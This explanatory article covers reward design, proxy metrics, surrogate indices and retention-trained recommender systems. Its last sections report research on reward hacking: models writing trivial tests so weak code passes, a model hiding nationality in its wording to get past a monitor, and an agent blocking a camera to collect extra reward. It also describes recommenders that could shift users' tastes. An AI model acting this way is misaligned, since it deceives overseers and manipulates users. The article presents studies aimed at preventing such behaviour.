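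Pitis proves that the problem is general. A combined preference should follow the usual rules of rational choice, rank two options equally whenever every objective does, and rank tomorrow's options the same way today and tomorrow. A weighted sum meets these requirements if the objectives share one discount factor, but no combined Markov reward meets them all if the discount factors can differ.

Memory also solves this problem. After a day of play, the software multiplies the weight on each objective by that objective's discount factor, so play now counts for 0.5 and work for 0.9. Playing once more before starting work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68. Starting work immediately is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the person keeps to the plan. The software needs to store only one extra number per objective.

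The method does not determine the discount factor for the combined objective, and Pitis leaves the choice open as a normative question, meaning one about what ought to matter. Sticking to the original plan also lets the first day's preferences control every later day. Pitis suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade, which gives up a little consistency, but someone then has to choose how quickly it fades.

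### Outcomes that nobody wrote down

These proofs all start from a goal that someone already has, so none of them deals with outcomes that nobody has thought of. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) approaches this problem by comparing reward functions to contracts. An ideal employment contract would fix the worker's pay for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. People don't think of everything, extra clauses take time and money to write, and some events are hard to describe or to prove in court. It can also be sensible to leave a gap and renegotiate after learning more. The paper argues that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and that errors in them are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

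A reward can leave out an outcome that would have been easy to describe. OpenAI rewarded software for points in a boat-racing game, and the software learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finish the race. The designers hadn't anticipated that rewarding points would lead to anything other than finishing. Agrawal and colleagues quote the economist Jean Tirole on the same problem in contracts, where the parties could easily foresee a rise in the price of oil but may not think to allow for it.

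Contracts between people work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps with unwritten norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention the vase in the way. The worker walks round the vase, knowing that anyone who broke it would be blamed, billed or sacked. A robot whose reward counts only boxes would ignore the vase. A person writing a shop's emails wouldn't send a Mother's Day offer to a customer who had just cancelled an order because her mother had died, even if the job paid a bonus for sales. Software built on a language model may have learned such norms from its training text, but rewarding it for sales does nothing to reinforce them.

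One remedy is to reward the system for much broader results. For software that labels photographs on a social network, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest considering the size of the network, advertising revenue, staff recruitment and bad publicity. They mention Google's software labelling black people as gorillas, which probably worsened several of these measures. A broad measure can therefore reflect a harm that nobody listed in advance. But it does so only after the harm has happened, and everything else that affects the business also affects the measure, so the software may not learn which action was responsible.

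Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991) on jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A school may therefore do better to pay a fixed salary, even though it can measure test scores well.

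A shop's newsletter with ten spaces raises the same problem. Promotions bring in sales this week, while useful articles keep people subscribed but sell nothing. Software rewarded for weekly sales will fill all ten spaces with promotions. The school's solution doesn't transfer directly, because a teacher on a fixed salary may still want to teach well, whereas the software is driven only by its reward. Halving the reward for sales wouldn't help either, since multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The shop would have to cap the sales that count towards the reward, reserve some spaces for articles, or give articles their own score, even a rough one.

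Most of the difficulty lies in specifying what the firm wants and in getting evidence about what its actions will do. Engineers can already work around many of the limits on what a reward can express by keeping a better record of the past or adding a separate rule. Even if those limits disappeared, and the shop could write "by email or in the app, but not both" and "lose no more than 0.8% a week" directly into the score, it would still lack data on policies it had never tried. Its owner would still have to choose between discounting at 10% and at 40%, and the bereaved customer would still get the Mother's Day offer unless someone had thought of her.

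## Can early measurements stand in for long-term results?

A shop choosing this month's emails can't wait two years to see which subscribers stay. It can use a proxy metric, an early measurement used in place of a long-term outcome that can't be observed yet. Statisticians also call this a surrogate, a term from medicine, where researchers may judge a cancer treatment by tumour size before they know how long patients live.

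### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one forecast. They use two sets of data. The first comes from a new test, which shows who got the change and what they did in the first weeks, but not the long-term outcome. The second is a set of older records containing the same early measurements and the long-term outcome, but not who got the change. The method has three steps:

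1. In the older records, find the average long-term outcome Y for people with each combination of early behaviour S and background characteristics X. This average is the surrogate index.
2. Use it to give everyone in the new test a predicted outcome.
3. Compare the average prediction in the two groups of the test.

index(s, x) = average Y among people with S = s and X = x

estimated long-term effect = average index with the change − average index without it

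This works under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** who got the change was random, or as good as random once we allow for background characteristics.
- **Surrogacy:** among people with the same early behaviour and background, those who got the change have the same long-term outcomes as those who didn't. The change must therefore affect the outcome only through the early measurements.
- **Comparability:** early behaviour predicts the outcome in the same way in the new test as in the older records.

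Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. Researchers can't confirm the other two from the data, because the long-term outcomes of people in the new test are still unknown.

### A forecast gain that is really a loss

Suppose 80% of a news app's heavy clickers are still users after a year, compared with 50% of its light clickers. The app tries misleading headlines, which turn 10% of all users from light clickers into heavy ones. But readers also lose trust in the app, which makes everyone 5 percentage points less likely to stay. (The figures are invented.)

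| | Ordinary headlines | Misleading headlines, forecast | Misleading headlines, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy clickers, share of users | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Heavy clickers who stay | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Light clickers who stay | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| All users who stay | 62% | 65% | 60% |

The index forecasts a 3-point gain in retention, but the true effect is a 2-point loss. This is the surrogate paradox, in which people who click more are more likely to stay and the headlines increase clicks, yet fewer people stay. Surrogacy fails because the headlines also reduce trust, which lowers retention without lowering clicks. A larger test would make the forecast more precise but would not correct this error.

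Athey and colleagues give a similar example of an advertisement that attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. They suggest also measuring how long people stay on the website after clicking. The news app could likewise record how quickly readers leave an article, which would reflect some of their disappointment. The forecast would improve but would still be too high unless the measurements captured all the lost trust.

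### Why a good prediction about users can mislead

The example generously assumes that clicking more makes people stay. But heavy clickers may both click and stay because they enjoy the news or have more free time. A misleading headline can make light clickers click more without increasing their enjoyment or free time. If these differences explain the whole 30-point retention gap between heavy and light clickers, the 10% who switched stay at the light clickers' new rate of 45%, and overall retention falls 5 points to 57%.

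The older records would look the same in both cases. They are good enough to predict which users will leave, because heavy clickers do stay longer. But to choose headlines, the app needs to know how getting a person to click more affects that person's retention. Sigerson and colleagues report that their industry specialists broadly agreed this kind of bias is to be expected on online platforms.

### Nine years of results from job training

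Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. They treated Riverside as the new test and set aside the long-term results of its 5,445 participants. They used records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the older data. The outcome was the average employment rate over 36 quarters (nine years), which the programme had raised by 6.4 percentage points in Riverside.

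| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index was within 0.3 points of the true result. Assuming that the early effect would last gave nearly double the true figure, because the programme's effect later faded. But with only one quarter of data, the index was much less accurate than that assumption. The test was also a little easier than it looks, since the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine years being averaged.

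The full data also showed whether the assumptions held. Surrogacy did, since Riverside participants with similar records in the first six quarters later did about equally well whether or not they were in the programme. Comparability did not, since the employment rate over the nine years was about 1 percentage point lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with similar early records. The estimate may have remained accurate because an error that affects both groups equally cancels out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's.

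The index estimate has a standard error of only 0.6 points, half that of the directly measured effect. Much of this precision comes from assuming surrogacy. Without that assumption, Athey and colleagues could say only that the effect lay between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) provides some evidence from business too. Index estimates made after the first month were indistinguishable from the effect on 18 months of revenue, but choosing a policy by its revenue in the first one to six months didn't detectably beat the existing policy.

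### Learning from past tests

A firm can avoid much of the bias from comparing different kinds of users by studying its past experiments. For each experiment, it compares the tested change's effect on an early measurement with its effect on the long-term outcome. Google used its ad-quality experiments in this way to build its long-term score for ads.

The firm needs at least as many long tests as there are measurements in its index, and few firms have enough. Chance differences between test groups can also mislead it. Suppose it runs 100 tests of changes that do nothing. Some groups will happen to contain more keen users, who click more and stay longer. Groups with more clicks will therefore also have better retention, and it will look as if raising clicks raises retention.

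Sigerson and colleagues describe one remedy, in which the firm randomly splits the users in each test into two halves and measures the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on retention in the other. If the half used for clicks happens to contain more keen users, this no longer affects the retention figure.

Netflix has used past tests to choose a new proxy for its main long-term metric. It developed statistical methods for this in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) and built the proxy as a weighted sum of several metrics. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) then compared the new proxy with the old one on 123 past tests of changes meant to increase engagement. For each proxy, the paper estimated how much the long-term metric would have gained if Netflix had used that proxy to decide what to launch. The new proxy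 did better, and Netflix adopted it.

A more elaborate proxy isn't always worth the effort. The specialists found it hard to improve on an autosurrogate, which is the short-term effect on the metric the firm cares about in the long run. The early employment effect in Riverside was an autosurrogate. It was a very poor estimate of the size of the long-term effect, but it correctly showed that the programme helped, and platforms mostly judge a proxy by whether it leads to the right decision.

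The size of a change's effect matters more when the change also has a drawback. Pinterest introduced badges that raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. A firm might accept some annoyance to users for a 7% gain but not for a 2.5% gain. An index of early measurements can also be too complicated to be useful, because managers lose trust in a score when nobody can explain why it changed.

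### What 95% agreement means at Netflix

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 Netflix tests that compared 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. The researchers used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days, and assumed that Netflix would launch any version with a statistically significant improvement. Decisions at 14 days agreed with decisions at 63 days about 95% of the time.

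Of the versions that the forecast would have launched, 79% also passed at 63 days. Of all the versions that passed at 63 days, the forecast found 65%. Together with the 95% agreement, these figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 versions:

| | Passes at 63 days | Doesn't pass at 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast says launch | 62 | 17 |
| Forecast says don't launch | 34 | 887 |

Never launching anything would have matched the 63-day decision about 90% of the time, because so few versions pass. The forecast is useful because it finds about two-thirds of the good versions in less than a quarter of the 63 days. It also never recommended a version that was significantly harmful at 63 days.

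Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are probably worthwhile even though they miss some successes. With shorter tests, Netflix would need to run about 53% more of them to make the same gains, but it could run up to four times as many. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that Netflix has enough equally good ideas to test.

The 63-day average includes the 14 days used to make the forecast, so the two agree partly because they share data. A change that slowly reduced people's interest over a year could also look acceptable at both 14 and 63 days.

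### Quality ratings and surveys

Short-term engagement fails most clearly as a proxy for long-term results when platforms try to improve content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from specialists at large platforms and from public sources. Ranking posts by predicted engagement does keep people using a service. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed, and over three months their time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

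Most platforms give weight to quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who sees it. Facebook removed some of these scores for a random group of users, including those used to push down clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. The group was viewing about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube pushed down "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group.

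A two-week test would probably have led both companies to the wrong decision. These are only two cases, known from leaked documents and books. Still, Cunningham and colleagues report that participants generally believed many kinds of quality score improve long-term retention.

Surveys are a less certain guide. Platforms ask a few users whether a particular post was worth their time, then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms represented already did this. One reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in answers. Wording matters too, since nearly everyone gives "worth your time" a 4 or 5 out of 5.

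Several platforms said at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. The paper's abstract says that surveys can increase retention, but its detailed discussion acknowledges that there is no clear public evidence of this. A correlation could also arise because contented users both give good ratings and stay.

A platform might reasonably use surveys even if they didn't improve retention. When Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to rank political posts in a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Surveys about the whole service would better measure users' own benefit, but they rarely detect the effect of a single change. Even Facebook's large 2018 ranking change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%.

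### Pinterest's downstream rewards

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues at Pinterest described a newer set of proxies based on what people do after they open a recommended image. They started with about 1,000 measures of a day's activity and looked for ones that preceded a lasting move from occasional to regular use. Clicking on more images than usual seemed to be a good sign, but it became a bad one when they adjusted for how many images the person had seen. Saving images and exploring related ones were good signs with or without this adjustment.

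These are still comparisons between users, so the engineers used them only to decide what to test. They then added two rewards and a penalty to the software that ranks images on the home page. One reward was for images that led to saves, downloads or screenshots later in the visit, with later actions counting for less. The other was for images that interested people in something new. The penalty was for images that people opened and abandoned almost immediately.

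| Reward | Successful visits | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for abandoned images (revised version) | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

A successful visit includes at least one action such as a save, search or download. The software was rewarded for some of these actions, so a rise in successful visits is partly a rise in the proxy itself. The number of weekly users is better evidence, and rewarding deeper visits raised it by 0.1%. A similar reward in the software that chooses notifications raised it by about 0.11%. Most of the home-page tests ran for only three to four weeks, which is too short to show that the gains last.

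### When the proxy becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The news app shows how this can happen even if the measure worked well before. Suppose it can choose among three headlines, again with invented figures:

| Headline | Clicks per 100 readers | Effect on retention |
|---|---|---|
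| Dull | 2 | None |
| Informative | 4 | +1 point |
| Misleading | 6 | −2 points |

As long as editors write only dull or informative headlines, choosing the one with more clicks always selects the better headline. If software that can also write misleading headlines replaces the editors, the same method selects a misleading one, which is the worst of the three kinds. Nobody could predict this from the app's records, because they contain no misleading headlines.

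One of Sigerson and colleagues' specialists gave an example involving notifications. Past tests might show that changes that raise use on day 7 also tend to raise it on day 60. A team that knows this could send everyone a notification every seven days. Use on day 7 would rise, but the team would have no reason to expect the usual benefit on day 60.

A proxy can also be misleading when nobody is gaming it. If a shop tests 100 equally good emails, one will score highest by luck. Choosing it does no harm, but the apparent gain won't last. The more options a system compares, the larger this false gain is likely to be.

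Netflix (2024) describes a related problem with the rewards that train its recommendations. A new model can earn a higher proxy reward while making members less satisfied in the long term. Netflix still regards the new model as an improvement and suggests refining the reward until long-term results improve too. A proxy may therefore need revising when the model improves, even if users haven't changed.

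### Deciding that a proxy has expired

Proxies also go out of date because products and users change. The specialists generally agreed that an index works well only for the kind of change it was built on. An index based on notification tests could be very misleading for a change to ranking, and one based on old notification tests may not suit new ones.

Pinterest found a fault in one of its proxies by measuring for longer. It first penalised any image that a user closed within a second without doing anything further. Overall results on the home page improved, but over a longer period engagement and retention got worse among less active users. The penalty also took activity away from other parts of the site. When the engineers looked at more and less active users separately, they found that half a second was a better cutoff for the less active group. In a month-long test with separate cutoffs,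 daily and weekly use rose in both groups.

A firm can find such faults only if it keeps some tests running after it has the proxy result. It should choose these tests at random, because teams usually stop a test early when the results are very good or very bad. If only the unremarkable tests continue, the firm learns little about how well the proxy works when effects are large. Even random checks can miss a fault if there are few of them.

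Even with the results of these checks, someone has to judge when to drop a proxy. They must decide how many wrong launches are acceptable and whether a new kind of change is too different from earlier ones for the proxy to apply. Sigerson and colleagues' specialists think it is appropriate for decision-makers to adjust a forecast when they know how a test differs from earlier ones.

The team that works with a proxy every day will often be the first to know how to game it, but if the team's own success depends on that score, it has a reason to keep using the proxy. It is therefore safer for whoever is responsible for the long-term outcome to decide whether to keep it. That person can set a date to stop using the proxy unless new long-term tests support it, and can decide in advance how large an error would end its use sooner.

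A company that replaces a proxy may have to accept worse results on the old one. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube reported that clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term.

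## What happens when a system is trained to maximise retention itself?

Early proxies are convenient because return visits are infrequent and can only be observed later. Some companies have still trained recommendation software on retention itself, rewarding it when people come back. They use reinforcement learning because a return visit may depend on everything a person saw during the previous visit, and ordinary ranking models score only one item or one list at a time.

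### Return visits as a reward

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, built one of these systems and put it into full use. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai and colleagues describe it in the usual terms of reinforcement learning:

- **State:** what the app knows when a user asks for more videos, including the user's profile, recent behaviour and the videos available.
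- **Action:** eight weights between 0 and 4. Other models already predict whether the user will like each video, comment on it, watch it for a long time and so on. The weights set how much each prediction counts, and the app shows the six videos with the highest totals.
- **Reward:** the time between the end of this visit and the start of the next, which the software tries to keep short.

If T₁ is the gap after this visit, T₂ the gap after the next one and so on, the software minimises

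T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.95, which worked better than the other values the team tried. It applies once per visit. If it applied at every request, a return after a visit of fifty requests would count for only about 8% of its value when the software chose the first videos.

### Which recommendation brought the user back?

Suppose someone watches sixty videos across ten screens on Monday evening and opens the app again on Tuesday afternoon. The software gets one reward for that return, and the reward doesn't show which screen helped bring the person back. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

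The standard solution is to keep updating a forecast of when the user will return. For example, the software might predict a gap of 20 hours after one screen, then raise its forecast to 26 hours when the user scrolls past the next screen without watching much. It can learn from this before the user returns, by moving its forecast for the earlier choice towards 26 hours. That makes it less likely to choose the same weights again in a similar situation. When the user returns, the software uses the actual gap to correct the last forecast of the visit, and over many visits these corrections carry back to the earlier forecasts.

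The forecasts also reflect influences unrelated to the videos. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper from Pinterest, lists notifications, app design and changes in what the user wants among the possible reasons for a return. It adds that people may come back days or weeks later to something they saved. At Kuaishou, return times differ between weekdays and weekends, and very active users return quickly whatever they see.

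Cai and colleagues reduce this noise by dividing each gap by its predicted length. A user expected back in 4 hours who takes 8 scores 2, while one expected in 48 hours who takes 24 scores 0.5, so the second counts as the better result despite the longer gap. They also train separate policies for more and less active users, so that the heaviest users don't dominate training.

Some rewards hardly ever appear in the training data. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes another Kuaishou system, meant to build lasting relationships between viewers and video creators. About 3% of its training examples contain a click, 0.2% a new follow and 0.01% a gift to the creator. The system learns to predict these events together, so that the common ones help it learn about the rare ones.

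The same viewer and author may also not meet again for a long time, and Kuaishou keeps only a limited history for each user. The engineers could match an interaction with the next one between the same two people in only 47% of cases. They therefore trained a model to predict what the relationship would look like at the next meeting, and used its predictions to fill the gaps. This can introduce errors, and Li and colleagues calculate a limit on how far those errors can distort the value of an action:

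largest error in value = Lε ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest error in the predicted state and L measures how sharply the reward changes with the state. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this limit by 100. Real errors may be far below the limit, but the formula shows why a system that gives more weight to future rewards needs better predictions.

### Judging a new policy from an old policy's records

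A new system could learn by experimenting on real users from the start, but its early mistakes would annoy many of them. Engineers therefore usually begin with records of what an older system did. But the new system will make choices the old one seldom made, so the records contain little evidence about how those choices affect users.

The usual correction gives more weight to the records that resemble the new policy. Suppose the old policy showed news on 900 visits and comedy on 100, and 60% of the news viewers and 70% of the comedy viewers returned the next day. The new policy would show comedy 80% of the time. Each comedy visit then gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 and each news visit a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.22, which gives an estimated return rate of 68%. Most of that estimate rests on 100 visits. (The figures are invented.)

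Long sequences make this much worse, because the weights multiply. Ten comedy recommendations in a row would get a weight of 8¹⁰, or about a billion, so one unusual user could determine the result. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, capped the weights at 5. A cap makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards the old policy. Weighting also can't help with recommendations the old policy never made.

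Training on old records can also fail. When a neural network learns its forecasts from other forecasts, using data collected under a different policy, those forecasts can grow increasingly inaccurate. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, the performance of two standard methods peaked after about 40 rounds of training and then quickly got worse. The researchers' own system stayed stable. It was trained using a second network that imitated users, which the researchers kept correcting against the real records.

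A reward can be a good sign of conversion among users and still favour the wrong options. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a company that wanted conversions within 30 days but rewarded its software for same-day responses. Users who responded the same day were more likely to convert, but the options that produced the most same-day responses tended to convert worst, with a correlation of about −0.8 between the two. The researchers could check this because the company had assigned some users options at random. In its next test, of five push messages, the company again chose at random in 10% of cases.

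### Large gains on paper, small gains in live use

Early researchers reported impressive results without testing their systems on users. Zou and colleagues used 17 days of records from an online shop and rewarded their software for clicks, how far people scrolled and how soon they returned. They estimated that users would return after 3.90 days on average, compared with 5.74 days under the best existing method. The version rewarded only for quick returns also had more estimated clicks per visit than the version rewarded only for clicks (3.7 against 2.6).

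This would be a strong argument for training on retention if the estimates were sound, but the estimated average gap for one of the older methods was 18.3 days, longer than the longest gap in the data, which was 17 days. The ranking of the methods may still be correct, but the estimates are hard to accept as forecasts of what customers would do.

Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, tried to avoid writing a reward for each recommendation. Their idea was to show a person two users' histories, one becoming more active and the other less, and ask which was better. A model then gives every step a reward, chosen so that the preferred history tends to have the higher total. If the totals are A and B, the model's probability that the person prefers the first history is

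e^A ÷ (e^A + e^B)

Totals of 3 and 2, for example, give a probability of 73%. The method turns a single judgement of a hundred recommendations into a hundred small rewards, which makes learning much easier. But a user's history can improve for reasons unrelated to the recommendations, such as the end of exams, and the model may then reward whatever the app was showing at the time.

In the experiment, a program rather than a person made the comparisons, using a formula that gave more points when users returned sooner than their own average. On records from about 100,000 users of a short-video app, the new method's estimated score for visit frequency was 55% higher than the best alternative's. That score measures how well a policy matches the histories in which users became more active, so a 55% higher score doesn't mean 55% more visits.

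Kuaishou's live test produced much smaller gains. Cai and colleagues compared their system with an automatic search for good ranking weights, a common method in the industry. After about 100 days, people in the new system's group opened the app 0.45% more often. The number of daily users was 0.2% higher, next-day retention 0.053% higher and seventh-day retention 0.063% higher. On an app with 10 million daily users, a 0.2% rise is 20,000 more people a day.

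Most of the improvement in daily users and retention came between days 80 and 100, so a month-long test would have missed it. The delay doesn't show that users were slow to adapt, because the software was still learning throughout the test. The test also can't isolate the effect of rewarding retention, because the objective also rewarded watch time, likes, comments and shares, which together had the same weight as retention.

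A simulation by the same team comes closer to isolating the value of looking ahead. With a basic version of the software, simulated users returned after an average of 2.00 days when it counted only the next gap between visits, and 1.96 days when it also counted later gaps, with γ at 0.9.

The most direct live comparison between a short-term goal and retention comes from the much simpler job-matching system mentioned earlier. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* describes a four-week test in late 2025 on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese service. About 3,000 recruiters saw candidates ranked by the chance of a match. A similar number saw a ranking that also favoured candidates who had recently heard from fewer than three recruiters and were therefore more likely to leave. Candidates in the second group had 4.3% lower odds of leaving, but with about 20,000 candidates in each group, the result is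 compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 10% to a rise of about 1%. Both groups of recruiters also saw many of the same candidates, which would hide part of any real effect. Matches didn't fall, and there was no sign that companies were more likely to leave.

Pinterest considered reinforcement learning too difficult to run across its different products, so Wang and colleagues used the proxies described earlier. They set the weights so that immediate engagement stayed level, and the gains in weekly users were about as small as Kuaishou's gains in daily users.

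| System | Evidence | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Estimate from a shop's records | Best existing method | 3.90 days between visits instead of 5.74 |
| Xue and colleagues | Estimate from a video app's records | Best existing method | Visit-frequency score 55% higher |
| Cai and colleagues | Live test, about 100 days | Automatic search for ranking weights | 0.2% more daily users |
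| *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* | Live test, 4 weeks | Ranking by chance of a match | 4.3% lower odds of leaving, not significant |
| Wang and colleagues | Live tests, mostly 3–4 weeks | Ranking by immediate engagement | About 0.1% more weekly users |

The measures differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between the estimates and the live test results is still large enough to matter. This is probably partly because live tests compare new systems with software that engineers have already improved for years, and partly because estimates from old records overstate how well new policies perform.

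### Returning to something you wish you used less

Cai and colleagues say that retention reflects user satisfaction. People do tend to leave services they dislike, but they may also return out of habit.

For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid one randomly chosen group to spend less time on social media and similar apps for three weeks. The group cut its use by 39%, and it still used the apps less than other participants did for at least six weeks after the payments stopped. This lasting difference suggests that how much people use the apps now affects how much they use them later.

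Another group got a tool for limiting their own future use, and their use fell by 16%. People who were content with the time they spent would have had little reason to limit it. Allcott and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 16% reduction comes directly from the experiment.

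These results matter more for a system rewarded for future visits than for one rewarded only for clicks. Suppose a notification brings someone back today and makes a visit on each of the next thirty days one percentage point more likely. A system that counts only immediate opens credits the notification with one visit, while a system that weights future visits almost as heavily as today's adds nearly 0.3 of a visit for the habit. The reward is the same for someone learning Spanish, who may be glad of the habit, as for someone trying to get to sleep, who may not be.

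Kuaishou's team reported that people opened the app more often, but not whether they were glad they had. A firm could find out by offering some users in each group of an experiment a way to limit their own use, then comparing how many in each group chose it.

### Gaining by changing what people like

A system that looks ahead can also earn more by changing its users. Suppose documentaries bring a viewer to an app five times a week. Angry political clips bring the same viewer only four times in the first week, but they change the viewer's taste, and from then on they bring six visits a week. (The figures are invented.) With a weekly discount factor of γ, the total values are:

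Documentaries: 5 ÷ (1 − γ)

Angry clips: 4 + 6γ ÷ (1 − γ)

A myopic system chooses documentaries, but once γ is above 0.5, the clips are worth more. At γ = 0.9, the clips score 58 and the documentaries score 50. The software can end up manipulating viewers without anyone designing it to, just by learning that viewers who get the clips visit more often later.

Asking the viewer doesn't settle whether this is a harm, because the viewer prefers documentaries in the first week and the clips a month later. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues show that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. They also compare eight ways of defining what the system should aim for when preferences change. Each one either permits some undesirable influence or is so cautious that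 it rules out changes people would welcome, such as coming to enjoy a new kind of music.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) offers a partial remedy. The designer chooses which changes in taste count as safe, such as those that would have happened without the system. The reward function then penalises the system for shifting users' tastes beyond those changes. In tests with simulated users, the penalised system avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

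A system can raise an app's average click rate by changing who uses the app, as well as by changing what they like. If half of the users click on 10% of items and the other half on 2%, the average click rate is 6%. Driving away the second half raises it to 10%. A reward that adds up everyone's visits would fall, but a reward based on the average remaining user would rise.

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that such behaviour can appear even when designers meant the software to consider only the next step. In their simulations, a second layer of training adjusted how the software learned, based on its later performance. This sometimes favoured software that raised its score by changing its users. One remedy was to keep moving each learner to a different population, so that it didn't benefit from changes it had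 caused. A company that tries several short-sighted algorithms for three months each and keeps the one with the best final figures may create the same incentive without noticing.

All of these demonstrations used simulations, so none showed a real recommender changing people's tastes to earn more reward. Existing systems may also give too little weight to the distant future to gain much from doing so. Kuaishou's discount factor (γ) of 0.95 gives all future visits combined the weight of about twenty undiscounted visits, or four days of use for someone who opens the app five times a day. A change in taste that took a year to increase reward would therefore add almost nothing to the discounted total. Raising γ would give loyalty more weight, but would also increase the reward for slowly influencing people's tastes.

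### One step at a time, with an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to plan for the future without letting software discover its own long-range strategies. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action with the highest value of

reward now + later rewards that the system has learned to expect

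MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer is a person or another model that judges how useful the action is likely to be later. The system is trained only on each step's total, so it gains nothing from setting up a reward for itself several steps later.

In the example, documentaries score 5 in the first week and angry clips score 4. Suppose the overseer adds 0 to the documentaries' score and subtracts 2 from the clips' score because the clips seem likely to leave the viewer worse off. The system then chooses documentaries. It never learns that the clips would have brought more visits later, because later visits don't count towards its score. But an overseer who cared only about visits and foresaw the change in taste might add 2 to the clips' score, and the system would then choose them. MONA limits the system to plans that make sense to the overseer,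 so the result depends on what the overseer values.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method on three artificial tasks, none of which involved recommendations. They were looking for multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high score in a way the designer wouldn't want.

In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its score depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the program passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, its score was lower, but its programs did better on good tests that it hadn't written.

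In another task, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

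In the last task, software had to push one box into a hole on a simple grid while it was monitored by camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes for double the reward. MONA prevented this. Letting the software optimise over more steps made the cheating more likely. When it optimised only one step ahead, poor guidance from the overseer made the task harder to complete.

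The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job, and the hidden signals came back. Approval therefore has to rest on whether a step looks sensible in advance, not on how it turned out. That rules out scoring each recommendation by whether its viewer came back, which is the outcome Kuaishou's system learns from. Editors or a separate model could instead judge which recommendations are likely to serve people well over the next year.

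MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and it also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have discouraged it. The researchers propose MONA for future systems whose plans people can't follow. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they consider better monitoring enough.

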